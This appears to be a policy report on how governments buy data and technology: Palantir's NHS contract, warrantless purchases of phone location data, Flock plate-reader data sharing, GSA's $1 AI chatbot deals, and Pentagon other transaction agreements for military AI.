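Once the platform was in use, leaving became difficult. Rob Thompson, the NHS's chief digital officer, told the committee that the benefits would stop during a move to another supplier. Hennessy said that organizations that had the least technology beforehand were most at risk of lock-in. In November 2026 a government review reportedly concluded that replacing Palantir within four months was impractical. In *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract*, Hegarty (2026) replied for Foxglove that the contract required Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after it ended. Ministers could therefore have ended the contract in 2027 and kept the service running while they changed supplier. They instead extended it by 24 months, which leaves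 Palantir as the main supplier until 2029.

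## Can agencies get data from companies that they could not collect themselves?

The NHS gave Palantir access to records that the government already held, but companies can also supply data to the government. US agencies have bought phone location records, although they would normally need a warrant to demand similar records from a phone company. Agencies can also search records that other public bodies keep on a vendor's shared platform, as federal agencies did with license plate data from Mountain View, California.

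Legislatures often protect privacy by limiting what an agency may collect. An agency that buys or borrows access to someone else's records isn't collecting them itself, so those limits may not apply.

### How scattered records lead to a name

Phone location data usually starts with an ordinary app, and Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* traces how it reaches the government. A data broker may pay a weather app's developer to include code that copies the phone's location. Or the app may show an advertisement, and companies bid for the space in an automated auction that can send the phone's location to many bidders. Even the losing bidders can keep it. Each record carries an advertising ID, a code that identifies the phone but not its owner. Venntel, a broker that sells to the government, told clients it drew on more than 250 million devices and 15 billion location points a day.

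Software can search these records, which are too numerous for anyone to read. Locate X, a tool from the data company Babel Street, lets an analyst draw a boundary on a map, list the phones that were inside it during a certain period, and see where they were before and after. If one of those phones is usually at the same house overnight, the analyst can look up the house in property records and probably find the owner's name. BuzzFeed News described investigators at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) matching data in this way. Resch cites a 2013 study in which just four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people in a dataset of 1.5 million.

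Agencies can search phone locations without AI, but AI can add photographs and text to the search. In September 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) bought two tools from the company Penlink. Webloc searches phone locations. Tangles finds faces in images, tries to identify them and judges the sentiment of social media posts, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE acquires cellphone location data and social media monitoring tools* (2026). With both tools, an agent could in principle identify the phones at a protest, then find their owners' faces and opinions.

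Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long opposed these purchases, called them "particularly dangerous" because AI can comb through private information, according to McDowell News' *A bipartisan team defends privacy rights*. Better software reveals more from the same records, so a legislature that did nothing about phone data in 2019 permits much more surveillance today under the same laws.

### Does buying data require a warrant?

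In the 1970s, the Supreme Court exempted many business records from the Fourth Amendment's warrant requirement. It reasoned that customers who gave information to a bank or phone company took the risk that the company would pass it on. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) narrowed the exemption. Investigators had obtained 127 days of records showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had used. The Court held that getting even seven days of such records was a search, which generally requires a warrant. People take their phones almost everywhere, and the records let police look back through anyone's movements, even those of people who were not suspects at the time.

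In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court extended that protection to shorter periods. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had required Google to hand over location records for phones near the scene. The Court ruled that this was a search, even though a company held the data and some of it covered only two hours. The Court did not decide whether the police's warrant was valid.

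In both cases, the government forced a company to hand over data. Agencies argue that a purchase is different because a broker sells its data willingly on the open market. At a Senate hearing in March 2026, Wyden asked FBI Director Kash Patel to commit to not buying Americans' location data. FedScoop (2026) reported that Patel replied that the FBI "uses all tools" and that its purchases of commercial information were consistent with the Constitution and federal privacy law. According to The Washington Times (2026), Patel also said the data had produced valuable intelligence, and Senator Tom Cotton defended the purchases.

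ICE has made a further argument in a heavily redacted legal memo that the ACLU obtained through a lawsuit. *DHS is Circumventing Constitution by Buying Data* (Venkatesh and Yu, 2026) reports that the memo distinguishes purchased data from the records in *Carpenter* because the purchased data comes with advertising IDs instead of names or phone numbers. This distinction is weak, since agencies can use the data to find out who went where. An earlier DHS memo, leaked to BuzzFeed News, was more cautious and suggested ways to "minimize the risk" of violating the Constitution, such as limiting searches to defined periods.

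The distinction between buying data and demanding it is harder to dismiss. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, compared a purchase to police paying a landlord for a spare key to a tenant's home. The comparison works only if people have a legal interest in a broker's records about them, as tenants do in their homes. *Chatrie* makes it easier to argue that they do, because the Court said phone users don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do." Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, think payment should make no difference. But Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* notes that the ruling did not address purchases, and warns that they may escape the Fourth Amendment unless the law changes dramatically.

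Resch found no court that had squarely decided the question, so for now buying phone data is lawful only in the sense that no court has forbidden it. Secrecy may be one reason courts haven't ruled. Published terms for Locate X barred customers from citing its data in court documents or using it to justify a warrant, so a defendant might never learn that the data played a part in the case. Litigation is also slow; the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie* seven years after police got the warrant.

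### What federal agencies bought

Most of what the public knows about these purchases comes from the ACLU's lawsuit, contract records and journalists. Venkatesh and Yu list the early contracts at Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and the Secret Service, and Resch adds several others.

| Buyer | Product | Date | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBP | Venntel phone location data | 2019 and 2020 | More than $2 million |
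| Secret Service | Babel Street subscription | 2019 | More than $600,000 |
| CBP | Babel Street renewal | 2020 | Nearly $3 million |
| FBI | 5,000 licenses for Babel Street's social media search tool | 2022 | Up to $27 million |
| ICE | Penlink's Webloc and Tangles | September 2025 | About $2 million |

Immigration and border agencies have also signed a $22.8 million contract for Thomson Reuters' CLEAR database, according to Reader Supported News' *US Lawmakers Move to Kill the FBI's Warrantless Wiretap Access*. The products agencies buy contain different kinds of data, and agencies wouldn't need a warrant for some of it. The case against buying phone locations without a warrant is the strongest because the Supreme Court has protected similar records twice.

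None of these contracts needed its own vote in Congress. The Penlink deal was worth less than one ten-thousandth of ICE's 2025 budget of $28.7 billion, so members who studied the budget would have had little chance of noticing it.

The purchases did break one law, the E-Government Act of 2002. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2023) found that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service had bought phone location data without the privacy assessments that the act and department policy required. Congress could have learned of the purchases early on from these assessments, which explain how a technology could use personal information. heise online's *US border protection used online advertising data for mobile phone surveillance* reports that CBP called its use of advertising data a pilot that ran from 2019 to 2021, but that the inspector general concluded agencies had used such data in real operations.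 Resch reports that CBP logged more than 55,000 searches over two years. One employee had used the data to track coworkers.

CBP then said it had ended its contract after the 2023 fiscal year. ICE told FedScoop in January 2024 that it no longer used the data, but it bought Webloc less than two years later.

### Congress considers a ban

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop the government from buying personal data that it otherwise needs a court's permission to get. The House of Representatives passed it in 2024 with bipartisan support, but it failed in the Senate, according to the ACLU of Wisconsin's *AB-667/ SB-679*. Congressional leaders also removed a similar ban from a defense bill that year, Reader Supported News reports.

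In 2026, supporters tied the ban to the renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which they expected Congress to approve. Section 702 lets spy agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, and they can collect messages from Americans in the process. It was due to expire in April. In March, Wyden and the Republican senator Mike Lee introduced the ban in a larger surveillance bill that would have renewed Section 702 for four years. Representatives Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, and Warren Davidson, a Republican, sponsored a House version. Lofgren's office argued that AI and commercial data sales had far outpaced the law.

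Davidson also tried to attach a ban to the House's own renewal bill (Office of Rep. Warren Davidson, *Davidson Introduces Amendment to FISA Reauthorization to Protect Americans' Data*, 2026). Later in April, the House voted 235–191 to extend Section 702 for three years without requiring warrants to search the collected data for Americans' information (Nextgov, *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension*, 2026). The two chambers never agreed on a long-term bill. Congress passed short extensions until Section 702 lapsed on June 12, and did not ban buying data. In July, Laperruque and Ringrose were still urging Congress to pass the act, which they thought would be faster than waiting for the courts.

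Legislators can close this gap. Montana passed a law to do so in 2025 with unanimous support, according to the ACLU of Wisconsin, but that law doesn't bind federal agencies.

The Wall Street Journal revealed in 2020 that CBP and ICE were buying phone data, and members of Congress have debated the purchases repeatedly since, so the practice is hardly hidden from them. In April 2026, a senator named the FBI, ICE, CBP and the Pentagon as agencies that could buy such data, and warned colleagues that they would not get another chance to stop it that year (Congressional Record, 2026). The purchases continue mainly because Congress has not banned them.

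But Congress has not approved the purchases either. One chamber voted to ban them and the other did not, so they continued. Agencies can pay for the data from their existing budgets, so opponents have to get a new law through both chambers to stop them. This reverses the advantage that the power of the purse usually gives a legislature.

Members of Congress have also had poor information for judging whether a ban is needed. The Washington Times reports that Patel's testimony reversed what the previous FBI director, Christopher Wray, had told Congress in 2023. Wyden's office asked ICE for a briefing on Webloc in the fall of 2025. ICE scheduled it for February 10, 2026, then canceled it the day before without explanation, according to Common Dreams. Neither episode proves that an agency meant to prevent a ban.

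### When outsiders can search a city's plate data

A city council can also set a limit that proves ineffective. Flock's license plate readers send their records to a database the company runs. Each police department decides which other agencies may search its records, and a single search can cover the cameras of many departments. Fort Collins police relied on this sharing before they had their own cameras. Flock has more than 90,000 cameras in 49 states, according to *Why My Texas Town Took Action Against Flock Cameras*, a Texas Observer article by a San Marcos, Texas, council member.

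Sharing clearly helps police, since a stolen car may cross several city limits in an hour. It also makes a city's privacy rules depend on the vendor's settings and on how officers elsewhere behave.

Mountain View's police chief designed the city's Flock camera program to keep out immigration enforcement and agencies from other states. An audit then found that the system had not enforced those limits and that federal agencies had searched the city's data without authorization. The findings led the council to end the contract. Lee's *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* points to system-level settings, such as "National Lookup," that cities may not fully understand or control.

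Mayor Emily Ramos said the cameras had not operated "within the parameters we agreed to" and accused the vendor of violating state law. Lee cites no court ruling on that accusation and doesn't say whether the federal agencies knew about the city's limits, so it isn't clear that anyone meant to get around them. The council could weigh in only after outsiders had seen the data, but even a unanimous council vote for the same limits would have failed because the software did not apply them.

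Correct settings may not be enough, because a local officer with a valid account can run a search to help immigration agents. The system would treat it as an ordinary search by an approved police department. The San Marcos council member writes that journalists have found that officers gave immigration enforcement as a reason for searches, and that Texas state police used Flock for this purpose. The immigration-related searches in Denver's logs fit this pattern. But a logged reason doesn't show that a federal agent asked for the search or received the result. To prevent such searches, a city has to limit their permitted purposes as well as who may log in, and check that outside departments keep to those purposes.

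Federal agents may also get local data through fusion centers, offices where federal, state and local agencies share information. The country has about 80, and they rely heavily on federal grants. EFF cites a report by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy advocacy group, which alleges that ICE agents used a center in the Philadelphia area to search the city's license plate reader data for undocumented drivers. EFF gives no response from the city or the center. Philadelphia calls itself a sanctuary city, meaning one that limits its help with immigration enforcement. If the allegation is true, the agents got around that policy without a Flock account or the city's permission for each search.

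The Constitution may protect drivers less than phone users. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court distinguished phone tracking from an older case in which police had followed a car only on public roads, and plate readers also record cars in public. Laperruque and Ringrose doubt that courts will protect only movements in private places, because police could then track everyone entering and leaving a church as long as they didn't look inside. The appeals court that ruled against Baltimore's surveillance planes had already protected weeks of movements in public. Until courts settle the question, drivers' privacy depends mostly on legislation and local contracts.

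Cities worried about data sharing have responded differently. San Marcos let its Flock contract lapse in December 2025, although its police wanted to keep the cameras and asked the council to trust them with the data. The council member writes that residents were more worried about how Flock managed the data than about the local police. Fitchburg, Wisconsin, declined to renew its contract for 2027 and gave its police 120 days to find a provider that would give the city more control. Dunwoody, Georgia, delayed its renewal twice and approved it after negotiating more safeguards. Its mayor told Lee that shoplifting had closed stores and cost the city hundreds of jobs.

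On August 13, 2026, Flock responded to the wider criticism with new auditing and accountability controls for police (Duffy, 2026, *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*). Better auditing could help cities find misuse sooner, but an audit examines searches after they happen, when an immigration agent may already have found the driver. A council that wants its limits to work should have someone test them before the cameras go live by trying to search the city's data from an account that should be blocked. It also needs the right to see the search logs itself, since Mountain View discovered the problem only through an audit.

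## What happened when US federal agencies got AI for a dollar?

Federal agencies paid for phone location data out of their existing budgets. In August 2025, they began getting AI chatbots for so little money that they hardly needed a budget for them. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, arranged for any agency to get ChatGPT for a year for $1. Within weeks, it had similar deals for Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

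GSA made these deals through its OneGov program, which supports President Trump's March 2025 executive order to consolidate federal purchasing. GSA called its agreement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a "public-private partnership." By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, making them available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). At a dollar each, those orders would have cost about $120 in total.

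### The offers and what replaced them

| Product | Announced | First price | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | August 6, 2025 | $1 per agency | Usage-based prices at 50% off, from October 1, 2026 to December 31, 2028 |
| Claude | August 12, 2025 | $1 per agency, later $1 per user | One-month extension to October 31, 2026, then usage-based prices at 40% off |
| Gemini | August 21, 2025 | $0.47 per agency | Two extensions at the same price, now to February 28, 2027 |

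Accounts differ on whether Claude cost $1 per agency or $1 per user, and each was right at a different time. The deal GSA announced in August 2025 offered a year's access for $1 per agency. A year later, GSA's online list of current offers, *OneGov IT*, showed Claude at $1 per user and ChatGPT still at $1 per agency. GSA apparently changed Claude's terms in between.

Both prices are far below commercial rates. A department with 50,000 employees would pay $1 at the per-agency price, or $50,000 at $1 per employee. Commercial AI platforms typically cost $20 to $35 per user per month, according to an estimate from a legal challenge to the discounted prices, cited in Bell (2025), *GSA’s $1 or Less AI Deals*. At those rates, the department would pay $12 million to $21 million a year.

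Other companies made similar offers. GSA lists xAI's Grok at $0.42 per organization, Perplexity at $0.25 per agency and Microsoft's Copilot as free for the first year. In August 2025, GSA also launched USAi, a shared platform where agencies could experiment with AI models for free. About a year later, it began charging a platform fee plus usage costs, as Will reported in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (2026).

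The new prices for ChatGPT and Claude depend on how many tokens, or short pieces of text, the models read and write for an agency. GSA also opened the ChatGPT offer to state, local and tribal governments, with no minimum order. Google has kept Gemini at 47 cents. The first extension of that offer ran out on November 15, 2026, and GSA posted the second two days later, according to Will's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026).

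### Why federal law allows a nominal price

Agencies probably don't break the rules against adding to an appropriation or accepting voluntary services when a company provides AI to millions of officials for almost nothing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, worked out the reasons long before companies sold chatbots.

The rule against adding to an appropriation is about money. GAO once considered a GSA plan to use real estate brokers at no cost to the agency. GAO concluded that GSA would receive services and not money for the government, so GSA would have nothing to deposit in the Treasury and would not add to its appropriation. An agency that gets software for $1 is in much the same position. The answer might be different if OpenAI paid bills the agency already owed, as landlords did for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

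The ban on voluntary services, 31 U.S.C. 1342, does not cover all free services. Congress wanted to stop people from working for an agency without a contract and then claiming payment, which would leave lawmakers little choice but to provide the money. That problem does not arise when both sides agree in advance that the agency will owe nothing. According to *No-Cost Contracts Frequently Asked Questions* (2008), a no-cost contract does not violate the ban because the agency "incurs no financial liability."

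Paying $1 should be legally safer still for an agency, because it is buying something under a contract and doesn't need an exception to the ban or a law that lets it accept gifts. But the dollar may not be necessary, since Microsoft offered a year of Copilot for free alongside discounts on its paid products. A $1 price also attracts publicity, and there is no public evidence that any company chose its price for legal reasons.

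The same guide leaves open whether an agency can use a no-cost contract to get something that its appropriation doesn't cover. According to the guide, GAO had no case law on this. It adds that such a contract would not violate the voluntary services ban, but that the agency should bear in mind that it was still receiving a service. Office chatbots don't raise the problem, because agencies can ordinarily spend their operating funds on software, but a free system for a purpose that Congress had declined to fund would raise it.

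### Ask Sage's protest

Ask Sage, a small Virginia business that sells agencies a platform for using AI, tried to overturn the deals. Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, used to be the Air Force's chief software officer. On August 15, 2025, the company filed protests with GAO against the ChatGPT and Claude deals. GAO hears companies' complaints about federal contract awards. Ask Sage challenged the Gemini deal a week later, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025).

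Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Ask Sage argued the government must pay commercial prices for commercial products, and that no market price for these products was anywhere near $1. Chaillan also objected that agencies had no clear idea what they would pay after the first year, and he predicted lock-in.

Ask Sage also alleged in its protest that ChatGPT Enterprise ran on OpenAI's public cloud without approval from FedRAMP, the federal program that checks the security of cloud services. It made security complaints about Claude too, but those look weaker because GSA's offer included Claude for Government, which GSA described as supporting sensitive unclassified work at FedRAMP's "High" level.

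GAO never addressed any of these arguments, because of how GSA had set the price. GSA maintains a catalog of contracts, the Multiple Award Schedule, from which agencies can order on terms it has already negotiated. One of these contracts belongs to Carahsoft, a reseller that offers products from more than 300 companies. GSA added ChatGPT to Carahsoft's contract in June 2024 and Claude in July 2025. To create the dollar deals, it only had to change Carahsoft's price list. An agency could then place an order below any federal spending threshold.

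GAO ruled in *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), its December 18 decision on Claude, that changing an existing contract is a matter of contract administration, which it generally doesn't review. It makes an exception when a change exceeds the contract's original scope, because the agency might then have had to let other companies compete. But only an actual or prospective bidder for that contract can ask for the exception. Ask Sage sold its own products through Carahsoft, so GAO treated it as a supplier rather than a bidder. GAO dismissed the ChatGPT protest the same day for the same reasons.

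Chaillan accused the government of getting around competition through "exploitative loopholes," according to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025). Ask Sage had a commercial motive, since an agency with ChatGPT for $1 has less reason to pay for another platform. Still, the ruling leaves few companies able to protest. Smaller AI companies often sell through a reseller, and the reseller whose price list GSA changed had presumably agreed to the change.

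Nobody has ruled on whether the prices were lawful. GAO could still audit OneGov if a congressional committee asked, because its limits on hearing protests don't apply to audits. For now, the deals look like a lawful, good-faith use of an exemption. GSA announced them in press releases, which suggests it wasn't trying to avoid attention.

### Tillipman's case against the dollar price

In a March 2026 paper, Jessica Tillipman, who directs government procurement law studies at George Washington University, argues in detail against the prices. Tillipman compares them to a loss leader, such as milk that a supermarket sells below cost to bring in customers. FedScoop quotes Tillipman as writing that the low price makes the deal "sound exciting and low risk," while the larger costs come later.

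Section 3.501 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation covers this risk, which it calls "buying in". A company buys in when it offers a price below its expected costs and plans to recover the loss later through changes to the contract or overpriced follow-on contracts. Low offers are allowed, but contracting officers must guard against the later overcharging, for instance by getting a price commitment at the start for as much of the program as possible.

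Most OneGov buyers had no such commitment. On Carahsoft's site, Google warned that customers would have to renew at a per-user price, and OpenAI said its price would depend on the number of users. Anthropic said nothing about renewal. Tillipman estimated from public reseller prices that the increase could be substantial.

It is harder to say whether the companies were buying in, because that depends on what they planned. A dollar can't have covered the cost of running a chatbot for a large department, but a company might accept the loss to learn what officials need, or to keep a rival out, without planning to overcharge anyone. An OpenAI spokesperson told FedScoop that the program had let agencies understand the tools and "plan for continued use," which is a common aim of product trials.

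Tillipman worries less about technical lock-in than about habit. An agency can replace a chatbot without rebuilding its computer systems, but once employees have saved projects in it and organized their work around it, someone has to redo all that. "Most people just stay with whatever it is," Tillipman said in a webinar. Removing a tool may also push staff toward unapproved ones. In a Thomson Reuters survey cited by FedScoop, 27% of government professionals said they already used AI tools their organization hadn't approved.

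An agency would therefore have the most bargaining power before its staff get used to the product. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," Tillipman wrote. The paper's proposed remedies include binding prices after the promotion, public disclosure of the full terms and limits on pilots.

The renewals have partly confirmed this. Prices rose, and agencies had no agreed price to hold the companies to. But GSA got 50% off ChatGPT for 27 months, with no platform fee or spending commitment. It then got 40% off Claude, also with no minimum purchase, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Google kept its price at 47 cents, which suggests that the companies are still competing for federal customers. GSA may have more leverage negotiating for the whole government than a single department has once its staff depend on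 one product.

The discounts are also hard to judge. GSA announced a percentage off ChatGPT usage without giving a price per token, so outsiders can't compare it with what a large private customer pays. A discount doesn't cap the bill either. An agency that gets half off but doubles its usage pays the same as it would have for its original usage at full price. Usage could double quickly as agencies move from chatbots to AI agents, which may read and write far more text to finish one task.

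### GSA's defense

Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said that agencies "wanted the ability to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy acquisition." This is a good reason for a trial, because models change during the many months a federal purchase can take, and officials who have used several chatbots can better judge a bid. Stanton also argued that agencies that buy separately lose bargaining power and end up with different terms for the same product.

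GSA makes a similar case for USAi now that agencies have to pay for it. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026), GSA's Ryan Palmer says GSA does the "boring work" of acquisition and testing once so that other agencies don't have to repeat it. He says agencies used to run separate pilots and solve the same problems over and over.

The dollar deals were an odd way to test a chatbot, though. A department that gives one to all its staff at once has no comparable group without it, so it will struggle to find out whether the chatbot helped. It has also done much of the work of adopting the product before deciding whether to buy it. Officials would have learned more from a smaller test and been freer to say no.

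Agencies also started without knowing what they would pay later. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that the renewal price probably wouldn't be $1, but he expected companies to base it openly on usage and costs. In August 2026, GSA's Birgit Smeltzer said that OneGov prices "will eventually increase," according to Government Executive's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B* (2026). By contrast, San Diego's police knew what Flock's Nova would cost in its second year. Most agencies had also ordered before GSA issued the AI policy for new contracts that Will describes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

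USAi was closer to a proper trial, because an agency could compare models without giving its whole staff one company's product. GSA's argument would be stronger if agencies had started with USAi and bought chatbots afterward, but USAi and the chatbot purchases began in the same month.

### How much did the government save?

In September 2026, GSA put OneGov's total savings at roughly $1.68 billion. About $1.4 billion of that came from AI agreements, which had expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees.

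GSA didn't explain in its announcement how it arrived at $1.4 billion. The total works out to $400 per employee, or about $33 a month for a year, which is near the top of the $20 to $35 that Ask Sage gave as the usual commercial price. GSA seems to have assumed that, without OneGov, agencies would have paid close to full price for everyone who got access. The match could be a coincidence, since GSA may have counted several products per person or used other list prices.

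If that was the method, the result is much higher than the actual savings. An agency that has to pay $400 a year per license starts with the employees most likely to use it instead of buying one for everyone, and it asks for a volume discount.

OpenAI told FedScoop that it had more than a million users across federal, state and local government. A million licenses at Ask Sage's prices would cost between $240 million and $420 million a year. This estimate is rough, because the user count leaves out people who used only Claude or Gemini and includes many who don't work for the federal government. But it suggests that agencies would have spent far less than $1.4 billion on their own.

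Smeltzer thinks the total may be too low, because some agencies used OneGov prices to bargain for discounts elsewhere. Government Executive reports that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services negotiated technology discounts beyond OneGov. Those savings could be real, but a full account would also subtract the staff time spent adopting the tools. It would also subtract whatever agencies later overpay because the tools have become difficult to replace, though nobody can calculate that amount yet.

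### The health department's sole-source award

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) made Claude available to its whole workforce in December 2025. It had rolled out ChatGPT a couple of months earlier, according to FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*. Less than a year later, HHS said that only Claude would meet its needs.

In between, the department had to give up Claude. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, the Trump administration told agencies to stop using the company's products. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reported that HHS, the Treasury and the State Department confirmed they were complying, and that GSA removed Anthropic from USAi and the Multiple Award Schedule. HHS told employees they could no longer log in. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* quotes an employee of the Food and Drug Administration, which is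 part of HHS, as saying the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts."

That employee's remark supports Tillipman's point about the cost of switching, but it doesn't show that the dollar deal was to blame, since OneGov had no AI offers eighteen months earlier. The Food and Drug Administration had also used Claude in its own chatbot, Elsa, which it began moving to Gemini after the ban. At least some of the department's dependence on Claude probably came from this separate work.

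In August, a federal judge found the Pentagon's action against Anthropic unlawful, as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). By October, HHS was again describing an "existing Claude deployment." On October 19, 12 days before the $1 offer was due to end, the department published a notice of its intent to give Anthropic a sole-source award for "limited continuity of services."

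FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) describes how HHS justified the award. HHS said it needed chat, drafting, summarization, data analysis, access to applications and administrative controls. It argued that only Anthropic could meet the need, because Claude is Anthropic's own product and HHS needed to continue its existing Claude service. HHS plans to hold a competition later and sign agreements with several AI companies. FedScoop did not report the award's value, and neither HHS nor Anthropic answered its questions.

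This reasoning is close to circular. Only Anthropic can supply Claude, but the department has to explain why it needs Claude and not another chatbot. Its list of needs describes what most office chatbots do. Its staff had received ChatGPT first and had gone without Claude for part of the year. Tillipman told FedScoop that the notice appeared to be an admission of dependence, and that avoiding the trouble of switching is "not a normal justification" for skipping competition.

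A better argument for the award than the one HHS gave is that employees had already lost Claude once in 2026, and a short contract could spare them a second disruption while the department runs its competition. GSA did not announce a replacement for the $1 offer until eight days after HHS published the notice. The NHS gave a similar reason for extending Palantir's data platform contract. Such an extension is reasonable if the competition then takes place and other companies have a fair chance of winning.

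FedScoop could not tell from the notice which of the department's agreements the award would continue, so it's impossible to say how much of the new spending grew out of the $1 offer. This is the sequence Tillipman warned about, but Claude's earlier use at the Food and Drug Administration might have led to the same award even without that offer.

### When the cost reached Congress

Members of Congress could read about the dollar deals as soon as GSA announced them. GSA also offered Claude to members, subject to approval. GSA's public list gave prices and end dates, but only authenticated government users could open the sheet with the latest details of each agreement.

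Congress didn't receive a request for money. If a department had wanted to spend $20 million a year on chatbots, Congress probably wouldn't have voted on that contract, but the department would have had to take the money from something else or ask for more. Either way, the committees that write its budget would have had a figure to question and an occasion to ask what employees were doing with the software, which a $1 order didn't give them.

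If OneGov really saved $1.4 billion on AI, as GSA claims, then agencies obtained $1.4 billion worth of AI in about a year without Congress having to decide whether it was worth the money. Congress missed a smaller decision if the AI was worth much less, but in that case GSA also saved much less than it claims.

Agencies began to face real costs in September 2026, when USAi stopped being free. OpenAI's usage-based prices took effect on October 1, the first day of the 2027 fiscal year, and Anthropic's dollar offer ended a month later. Agencies that rely on Gemini may not face a higher price until March 2027. Agencies start preparing their budgets well over a year ahead, so they had to plan for 2027 before they knew what any of these products would cost.

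Usage-based prices will make later budgets hard to check too. Gartner, a research firm cited by FedScoop, warns that customers can't predict their costs because companies reveal too little about how they count and bill tokens. An analyst at Forrester, another research firm, adds that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill. With no minimum order, an agency doesn't have to pay for software it doesn't use, but it also never commits to a fixed sum that lawmakers could examine beforehand. The first full-year figures for ChatGPT will cover the fiscal year ending September 30, 2027, more than two years after GSA first offered it for a dollar.

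## Who sets the limits when military AI is bought by special agreement?

The federal ban that cut health department employees off from Claude in early 2026 grew out of a contract negotiation at the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything the law allowed, but Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human deciding on each strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an under secretary, Emil Michael, argued over those limits by email.

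Unlike the one-dollar chatbots, military AI can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Congress appropriates the money. But the Pentagon can spend it through other transaction agreements, which let officials write their own terms. Congress created this route and has encouraged the Pentagon to use it, so officials who use it aren't evading Congress. Oversight depends on how much Congress arranged to learn about these agreements.

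### How a prototype becomes a product

An ordinary federal contract comes with standard terms, but in an other transaction agreement, officials choose the terms they think the government needs. According to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), this flexibility can attract companies that haven't worked with the Pentagon before. Officials told GAO that the agreements also carry risks, including less oversight of a contractor's costs.

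The project has to be a prototype. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, prototypes include "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes," so adapting a chatbot already on sale to the public can qualify.

The deal must also meet one of four conditions. The easiest for an AI company to meet is that a "nontraditional defense contractor," roughly a company that doesn't usually do defense work, plays a significant part. The other three are that all the main participants are small or nontraditional businesses, that sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost, and that a senior official finds that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

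Officials must hold a competition "to the maximum extent practicable," which leaves them some discretion. But they have a good reason to hold one. If they chose the participants competitively and the prototype succeeds, they can give the same participants the production contract without another competition, even if the original request for proposals never mentioned production.

A competition for a modest prototype can therefore decide who gets a much larger order. A company that ignored the prototype because it was too small may not get another chance. The rule has a sensible purpose, since the Pentagon has already tested the product and a second competition would delay the purchase. But it means the first supplier doesn't have to win an open competition for the larger order, as Palantir did for its long-term NHS contract.

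### What Congress hears, and when

The duty to tell Congress about an agreement depends on its expected cost to the Pentagon, including all options.

| Agreement | Who must justify it in writing | Required notice to the defense committees |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, up to $100 million | Nobody | None |
| Prototype, over $100 million and up to $500 million | The head of the buying office | None |
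| Prototype, over $500 million | The agency's senior procurement executive | At least 30 days beforehand |
| Follow-on production, over $100 million | A senior acquisition official or agency director | When the official uses the authority |

Suppose the Pentagon holds a competition for a $200 million AI prototype, likes the result and orders $1 billion worth of the finished system. The head of the buying office has to justify the prototype in writing but doesn't have to notify Congress. The first required notice comes with the production award, when the Pentagon has already tested the system, chosen the supplier and decided to buy. Committee members can still object or cut the program's funds later, but by then the system works and troops may already be using it.

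The thresholds are based on the cost to the Pentagon, so they have the same weakness as a city's. A company that sells below cost to win military customers also makes Congress less likely to hear about the deal in advance.

Congress passed the current prototype law in 2015. In 2017 it told the defense secretary to establish a preference for special agreements in science, technology and prototyping programs. In 2022 it wrote a separate rule for large production awards, including the requirement to notify committees. In 2024 it let lower-ranking officials approve large prototypes, so agreements above $500 million, for example, no longer need an under secretary's approval. The thresholds had not changed by September 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*.

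Congress also kept a right to audit agreements that pay more than $5 million, which must generally let GAO examine the participants' records for up to three years after the final payment. A company is exempt if it has had no other agreement giving the government audit rights in the previous year. GAO may therefore be unable to audit the newcomers that these agreements are meant to attract.

GAO found that the Pentagon doesn't track critical information about whether the agreements work as intended. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Report Finds DOD Lacks Data to Assess Effectiveness* explains that the Pentagon records when a prototype leads to a production agreement of the same kind, but not when it leads to a standard contract. GAO says many projects switch to standard contracts for production. A committee that asked how many AI prototypes had become permanent systems would therefore get an incomplete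 answer, even from cooperative officials.

In 2025, the Pentagon ordered that other transactions become one of its default ways of buying, according to GovWin IQ's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use*. The order had mixed results across the department over the next two quarters.

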